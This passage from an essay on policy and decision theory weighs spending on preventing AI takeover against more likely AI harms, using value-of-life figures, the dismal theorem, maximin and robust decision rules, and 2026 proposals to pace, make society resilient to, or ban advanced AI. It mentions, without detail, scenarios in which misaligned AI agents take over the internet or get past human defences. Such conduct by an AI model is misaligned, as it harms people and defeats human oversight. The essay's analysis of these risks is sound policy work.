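3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

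The package therefore passes the test even with cautious inputs. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest input is again the size of the reduction. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that match what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. They call this a low bar. By their own estimates, the total risk for the decade is about 1.85 percent, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it. A reduction of that size is plausible for the pandemic measures, which include vaccines and monitoring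 for new diseases, but harder to judge for AI.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The success of the whole package would not show that the AI part was worth funding. With the same cautious values, $10 billion for AI alone would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. That is much easier to achieve than a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but separate evidence is still needed that the AI spending would achieve it.

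A country acting alone also ignores the benefit to most of the people it protects. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it pays.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, which they think would demand too much of people alive today. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people might cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents live cut off from everyone else, ready to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend that people who care about the distant future campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and persuade the public to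 pay for a few extra measures, such as refuges.

They also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one. That is true if fairly cheap measures would achieve most of the possible reduction, but not if the only reliable way to prevent a takeover were a long and costly halt to AI development, which current citizens might not think worth the cost.

### Paying to remove the risk completely

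Growiec and Prettner estimate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to be certain of avoiding extinction. In their main example, AI that shares human aims raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts future utility by 3 percent a year. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At every growth and discount rate they consider, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction combined with a 1 percent risk that AI turns harmful after 50 years.

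The same formula gives much smaller payments for smaller risks.

| Risk of immediate extinction | Share of consumption the planner would give up each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.002% |

These figures are the most it would be worth paying for guaranteed safety, but no such guarantee is available. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but their model does not include how much an extra dollar of research would reduce the risk. Jones's model does include this, so the optimal spending in it can be zero even when people would pay something to remove the risk.

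Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much risk the planner should accept to get the faster growth. The answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28 percent with a utility function that has a ceiling, which they consider more realistic, and to about 0.001 percent with a still more risk-averse one.

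The 0.28 percent figure also depends on how far current consumption exceeds the level at which life is just better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the level would be $1 a year. On their scale, people today are already so close to the ceiling that even immense wealth could add almost nothing. If people consumed only 100 times the minimum, the planner would accept a risk of about 6 percent. The payment to remove a 10 percent risk would change much less, from 87.5 to about 77 percent of consumption. Their case for paying a lot to avoid a large risk is therefore more secure than their estimate of how much risk is tolerable.

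### Small personal risks and the death of everyone

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from risks of around 1 in 10,000 that affect people separately. Applying them to extinction means extending them to larger risks and to deaths that happen all at once.

The first extension probably makes the value too high. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk might have to sell their house to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, and could not pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk. Jones's model allows for this by making each dollar of consumption more valuable as people give up more of it. This problem hardly affects Option B, because a change of 1 in 100,000 is smaller than the risks that researchers usually study.

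The second extension probably makes the value too low. Somebody who takes a dangerous job expects that if it kills them, their children and friends will survive. Growiec and Prettner cite an argument from evolutionary biology that people should be more averse to a risk shared by everyone than to the same risk taken separately, because survivors can have children who replace the dead, but extinction leaves no survivors. How people die may matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths. They suggest that preventing deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered plague also deserves a higher value.

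It is unclear how much these errors offset each other. Option B's benefits to Americans are worth 33 times its cost, so doubling or halving the value of life would rarely reverse the decision about it. A thousandfold error in the estimate of Option B's effect on the risk would reverse it.

### The COVID-19 comparison

Jones supports the calculation with a precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people and governments limited economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Jones suggests that if people accepted that cost, they should be willing to pay a similar amount to reduce an AI risk that is at least as large.

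The comparison shows that societies will bear large costs to avoid deaths, but it is little evidence of how much they should spend. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 percent was the best amount to spend. Some of the loss would have happened without any deliberate decision, because customers were ill or supplies did not arrive. The 0.3 percent is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not measure the benefit of the precautions, which was the deaths they prevented.

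In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used the value of life to estimate that people should have been willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 percent. The gap between 28 percent and the 4 percent actually lost might mean that people did too little, that further precautions would not have worked, or that the method overstates what people will pay.

During the pandemic, governments could also tell roughly from weekly figures whether restrictions were working. A government trying to prevent an AI takeover would have no such feedback, so it could not easily correct a budget that was too high or too low.

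### The dismal theorem

All these calculations put a limit on what people should pay. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how the limit can disappear (Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). Weitzman's result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns disasters whose probabilities nobody can measure well:

1. Suppose that extra consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer, so that somebody with almost nothing would benefit enormously from a little more.
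2. Suppose also that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, extreme losses become unlikely so quickly that the expected value of a little extra consumption in the future is finite.
3. In practice, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the curve a fat tail, so the probability of extreme losses falls much more slowly.
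4. As the losses get worse, the value of extra consumption now rises faster than the probability falls. Its expected value is infinite, so people should give up almost anything today to have a little more in the future.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. The problem has the same structure as Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging, except that the fat tail comes from a standard statistical method rather than a stranger's threat.

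Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has on the climate by putting a finite value on civilisation or the natural world, something like the value of a statistical life. This value is presumably very large, but nobody knows what it is, so the recommended policy depends heavily on the number the analyst chooses.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. It requires both a fat tail and harm that grows without limit. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's assumptions, people should pay even if the probability of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic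 to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as officials put a finite value on preventing a death.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not compare any policies. An infinite expected loss gives no reason to act unless some action would reduce it. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they might do should have no effect on the budget for asteroid defence.

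Nordhaus looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe economic declines were common, especially in poor countries, but the worst ones were not frequent enough to produce Weitzman's result unless people were much more averse to risk than economists usually find. This evidence is of little use for assessing AI takeover, because none of those declines came close to ending a civilisation.

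*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) replies to the first of these papers that the main idea does not depend on the particular mathematics. Nordhaus's own climate model used the same kind of utility function, and its support for gradual action relied on a guess about the damage from temperatures that nobody has experienced. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a finite result as proof that the inputs are sound. Jones's finite percentages also rely on a guess about how much spending reduces the risk.

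Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether remote possibilities dominate a calculation. A city planning for earthquakes might first ignore any that happen less than once in 100 years, and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. It could then repeat the analysis, including earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000 years, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the city has an answer. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes are determining the policy.

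A calculation that counts 330 million Americans at $10 million each passes this test. The largest possible loss is $3.3 quadrillion, so scenarios with a combined probability below one in a billion can add at most $3.3 million to the value of prevention. If the calculation instead counts every possible future person, the total may never converge, because a less likely future can always contain enough extra people to outweigh the ones already included.

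## Weighing takeover against more likely harms

AI-related fraud, job losses and accidents are much more likely than an AI takeover, and some people already suffer from them. Money spent on preventing a takeover can't also be spent on these problems, so governments and funds have to divide their budgets.

### What the next dollar does

A fund dividing money between preventing AI takeover and preventing more likely harms needs to know how many lives the next dollar would save in each area. The total size of each risk is a poor guide to this. If a takeover that would kill all 8.2 billion people has a 10 percent probability, the expected number of deaths is 820 million. Suppose AI accidents, such as crashes and wrong medical advice, will kill 1 million people over the same period. The takeover risk is 820 times larger, but no budget can remove all of either risk. The number of lives saved by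 each extra dollar also usually falls as spending rises, because people fund the best projects first.

Suppose the fund can divide its $1 billion between takeover research and accident prevention. Spending it all on research would save 82,000 lives in expectation, as in Option B, and spending it all on accident prevention would save 41,000. In each programme, the number of lives saved is proportional to the square root of spending, so four times as much money saves twice as many people.

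| Spending on the programme | Extra lives saved by takeover research | Extra lives saved by accident prevention |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million | 36,700 | 18,300 |
| Second $200 million | 15,200 | 7,600 |
| Third $200 million | 11,700 | 5,800 |
| Fourth $200 million | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| Fifth $200 million | 8,700 | 4,300 |

The fund should spend each $200 million where it saves the most people. Research gets $800 million and accident prevention gets $200 million, because the first $200 million spent on accident prevention saves more people than the last $200 million would if it also went to research. This division saves about 91,700 lives, compared with 82,000 if all the money goes to research.

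People who disagree about how effective the research is can still agree to fund both programmes. Research should get about $38 million even if it is a tenth as effective as assumed, and accident prevention should get about $2.5 million even if research is ten times as effective. But if the fund counts all 10 quadrillion possible future people, and preventing accidents does nothing for them, accident prevention should get less than one cent. Diminishing returns therefore justify spending on ordinary harms only when the stakes of a takeover are not astronomical.

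Some measures do not follow this pattern. A treaty that leaves out one major AI power might achieve almost nothing, so half the effort could produce much less than half the benefit. Present harms can also make a catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For instance, a government weakened by AI-generated propaganda might respond badly to a pandemic. Work on present harms would then also reduce existential risk somewhat.

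Fraud and job losses mostly cost money rather than lives, so comparing them with a takeover requires a common unit. If an American life is valued at $10 million, preventing $10 billion of losses is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives. Catastrophes are harder to price, but the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) recommends the same requirement for the most severe AI risks.

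### Judging each option by its worst case

Dividing the money this way requires an estimate of how much research lowers the risk. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. They are meant for Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) thinks that the risk of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years may be Knightian. He considers pure uncertainty rare, however, because officials can often give at least a range, such as 1 to 5 percent.

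The best-known of these rules is maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst case. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and another leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second option. Gardiner's defence of the rule relies on three conditions from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities.
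2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the amount they can be sure of.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which would rule out the mugger's claim to magic powers. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires knowing something about its probability.

The second condition rarely holds for AI. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In his example, a technology might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which makes little sense if society can easily afford that loss.

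In an earlier paper, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but described four conditions under which it is attractive. In the first two, the worst cases are either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that eliminating them still has the higher expected value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same precautions in both cases. The other two conditions are fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty. Even then, he thinks the choice is difficult if precautions are very expensive or would prevent "miracles" (unlikely but enormous benefits).

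Maximin also leads to strange choices when every option could end in catastrophe. A takeover might kill everyone whichever option the fund chooses, but under Option A 250,000 people would live a little longer first, so its worst case is slightly better. A fund following maximin would therefore choose Option A even if Option B cut the risk of takeover from 50 percent to 1 percent.

Governments deciding whether to sign a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence would face a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of error on each side. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction, while a country that wrongly halted could lose the benefits of AI and fall behind countries that did not comply. If these were the only outcomes, maximin would favour signing. But a country that broke the treaty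 might secretly build an unsafe system, or a pandemic that AI could have stopped might kill everyone. Once both sides include extinction, maximin no longer gives a clear reason to sign. Sunstein argued more generally in *The Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against every risk would forbid every step, including doing nothing.

Minimax regret, a related rule, selects the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the fund chooses Option A and its money would have prevented a takeover, it falls short by nearly 8.2 billion lives. If it chooses Option B and the money makes no difference, it falls short by 250,000. Under this rule, the fund should therefore choose Option B however unlikely the money is to prevent a takeover. Bostrom's Pascal should likewise hand over his wallet, since he could lose one happy day by giving it up but miss 1,000 quadrillion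 by keeping it.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the regret from unforeseen outcomes by a weight. A small enough weight on the mugger's story would keep Pascal from paying the mugger, but choosing that weight is almost as hard as choosing a probability.

### A lower bar for warnings

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price still uses probabilities but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, examining many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

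Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how much risk of extinction people should accept. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. Even a 1 percent chance of a takeover would be 100,000 times higher. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger must therefore be extremely confident, and Price thinks many critics have not considered how likely they are to be wrong.

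One objection is that a mugger could use this principle to stop people from doing anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this concern is reasonable, but replies that people have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the objection does not apply to AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

The reply is a good reason to investigate the danger, but like other replies that cite a high baseline, it does not show that any particular measure would help. Expensive action also requires a much higher probability of disaster than looking into a warning does. At $10 million a life, a $10 million investigation that removed 1 percent of the risk that every American would die would be worth funding if the probability of that disaster was above about 1 in 3.3 million. A $1 trillion programme that removed the same share would require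 a probability of about 3 percent.

### Measures that help in many scenarios

Another approach, which planners call robust decision making, is to look for a measure that does reasonably well in every plausible scenario, even if it is not the best in any. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites guidance on it from the research organisation RAND and a study that applied it to British state support for nuclear power.

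Suppose the fund does not know whether $1 billion of takeover research would achieve nothing, lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, or lower it by 1 in 10,000. It could also pay for defences that help against both takeover and accidents, such as better computer security. The table assumes these defences are three-quarters as good as the accident programme at preventing accidents and half as good as research at preventing a takeover. Returns diminish as before.

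| Use of the $1 billion | Lives saved if research achieves nothing | If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 | If it lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover research | 0 | 82,000 | 820,000 |
| Accident prevention | 41,000 | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Half on each | 29,000 | 87,000 | 609,000 |
| Defences against both | 31,000 | 72,000 | 441,000 |

Spending half on each programme achieves at least 70 percent of the best result in every column, while defences against both harms achieve at least half. If the fund puts everything into research or everything into accident prevention, it could achieve only a small fraction of the best result. Splitting the money can therefore be at least as robust as funding a measure designed to help with everything.

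Benthall (2026) argues in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that if somebody could use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, somebody might eventually design it without AI. Benthall concludes that people who fear this should invest in public health and in rules that discourage anyone from making such a virus, whatever tools they use.

This argument is convincing for pandemics but weaker for a takeover, because a sufficiently capable AI system might get past defences designed for human criminals. Robust choice also depends on which scenarios people include. Leaving out the scenario in which only specialised research can prevent a takeover amounts to treating it as impossible, but including the mugger's story means having to find a policy that does well if he is telling the truth.

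### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Some critics think talking about extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* was partly a response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested for this distraction. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style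 of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

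In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, where people who read about existential threats gave ratings 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

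These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about governments and foundations. A person can worry about two problems at once, but these institutions have limited money and staff, so moving a researcher from fraud to AI takeover leaves one fewer person working on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions.

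Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting rapid development made people worry about extinction.

Campaigners against AI takeover may also have a practical reason to discuss ordinary harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer problems, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

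### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals from autumn 2026 would divide effort very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for laws to slow the most advanced AI development without stopping it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for making society more resilient to whatever AI does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from US Congress members Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence.

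| Proposal | Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff | Main cost | Does it need Pascalian stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Not fixed, because developers can change it | More time to make AI safe | Weeks or months of delay for each new model | No |
| Resilience | No figure given | Less damage from many kinds of harm | Money and institutional reform | No |
| Ban | No figure in the sponsors' summary | No superintelligence, if other countries comply | The benefits of superintelligence | Only if the risk is very low |

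Amodei thinks that careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk of disaster very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who considers an AI takeover of the world impossible could still support pacing AI development to prevent such damage.

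The November proposal includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. For an upper bound on the resulting deaths, suppose each wait delays superintelligence by its full length, and superintelligence would have prevented all 170,000 daily deaths. A 90-day wait would then lead to 15.3 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Six such waits, or about a year and a half, would require a reduction of 1.1 points. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, the waits would have to remove about a ninth of it, which is a demanding requirement but not a Pascalian one.

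Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would add up to at most 84 days over six generations of models, and argues that the company should stop instead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The fixes are evidence that developers can use extra time well, but they don't show how much the risk of a takeover fell.

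Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they call resilience the most neglected part. This is a form of robust choice, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. But a slow-changing society may not slow down an AI system that is trying to take control. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10 percent would probably also want to fund work aimed directly at preventing it.

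Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". If that money pays for the best projects, the next dollar from another donor will achieve less.

The bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the bill, says that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10 percent. At that level of risk, the case for the ban does not depend on astronomical stakes. At $10 million a life, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would be worth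 $33 trillion to Americans, slightly more than a year's US GDP. This method probably overvalues such large reductions in risk.

For someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01 percent, removing all of it would be worth at most $330 billion, or about 1 percent of a year's GDP. A permanent ban would probably cost much more than that, so this person could justify it only by counting enormous numbers of future people. The ban would be worth even less if other countries kept building, because some of the risk would remain. The sponsors want international agreements to prevent this, but the bill can bind only the United States.

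In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. A pause would give up fewer of advanced AI's benefits than a permanent ban, because people could still build it once they knew how to do it safely. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The benefits lost to the pause would therefore depend largely on how long the government took to set up the agency.
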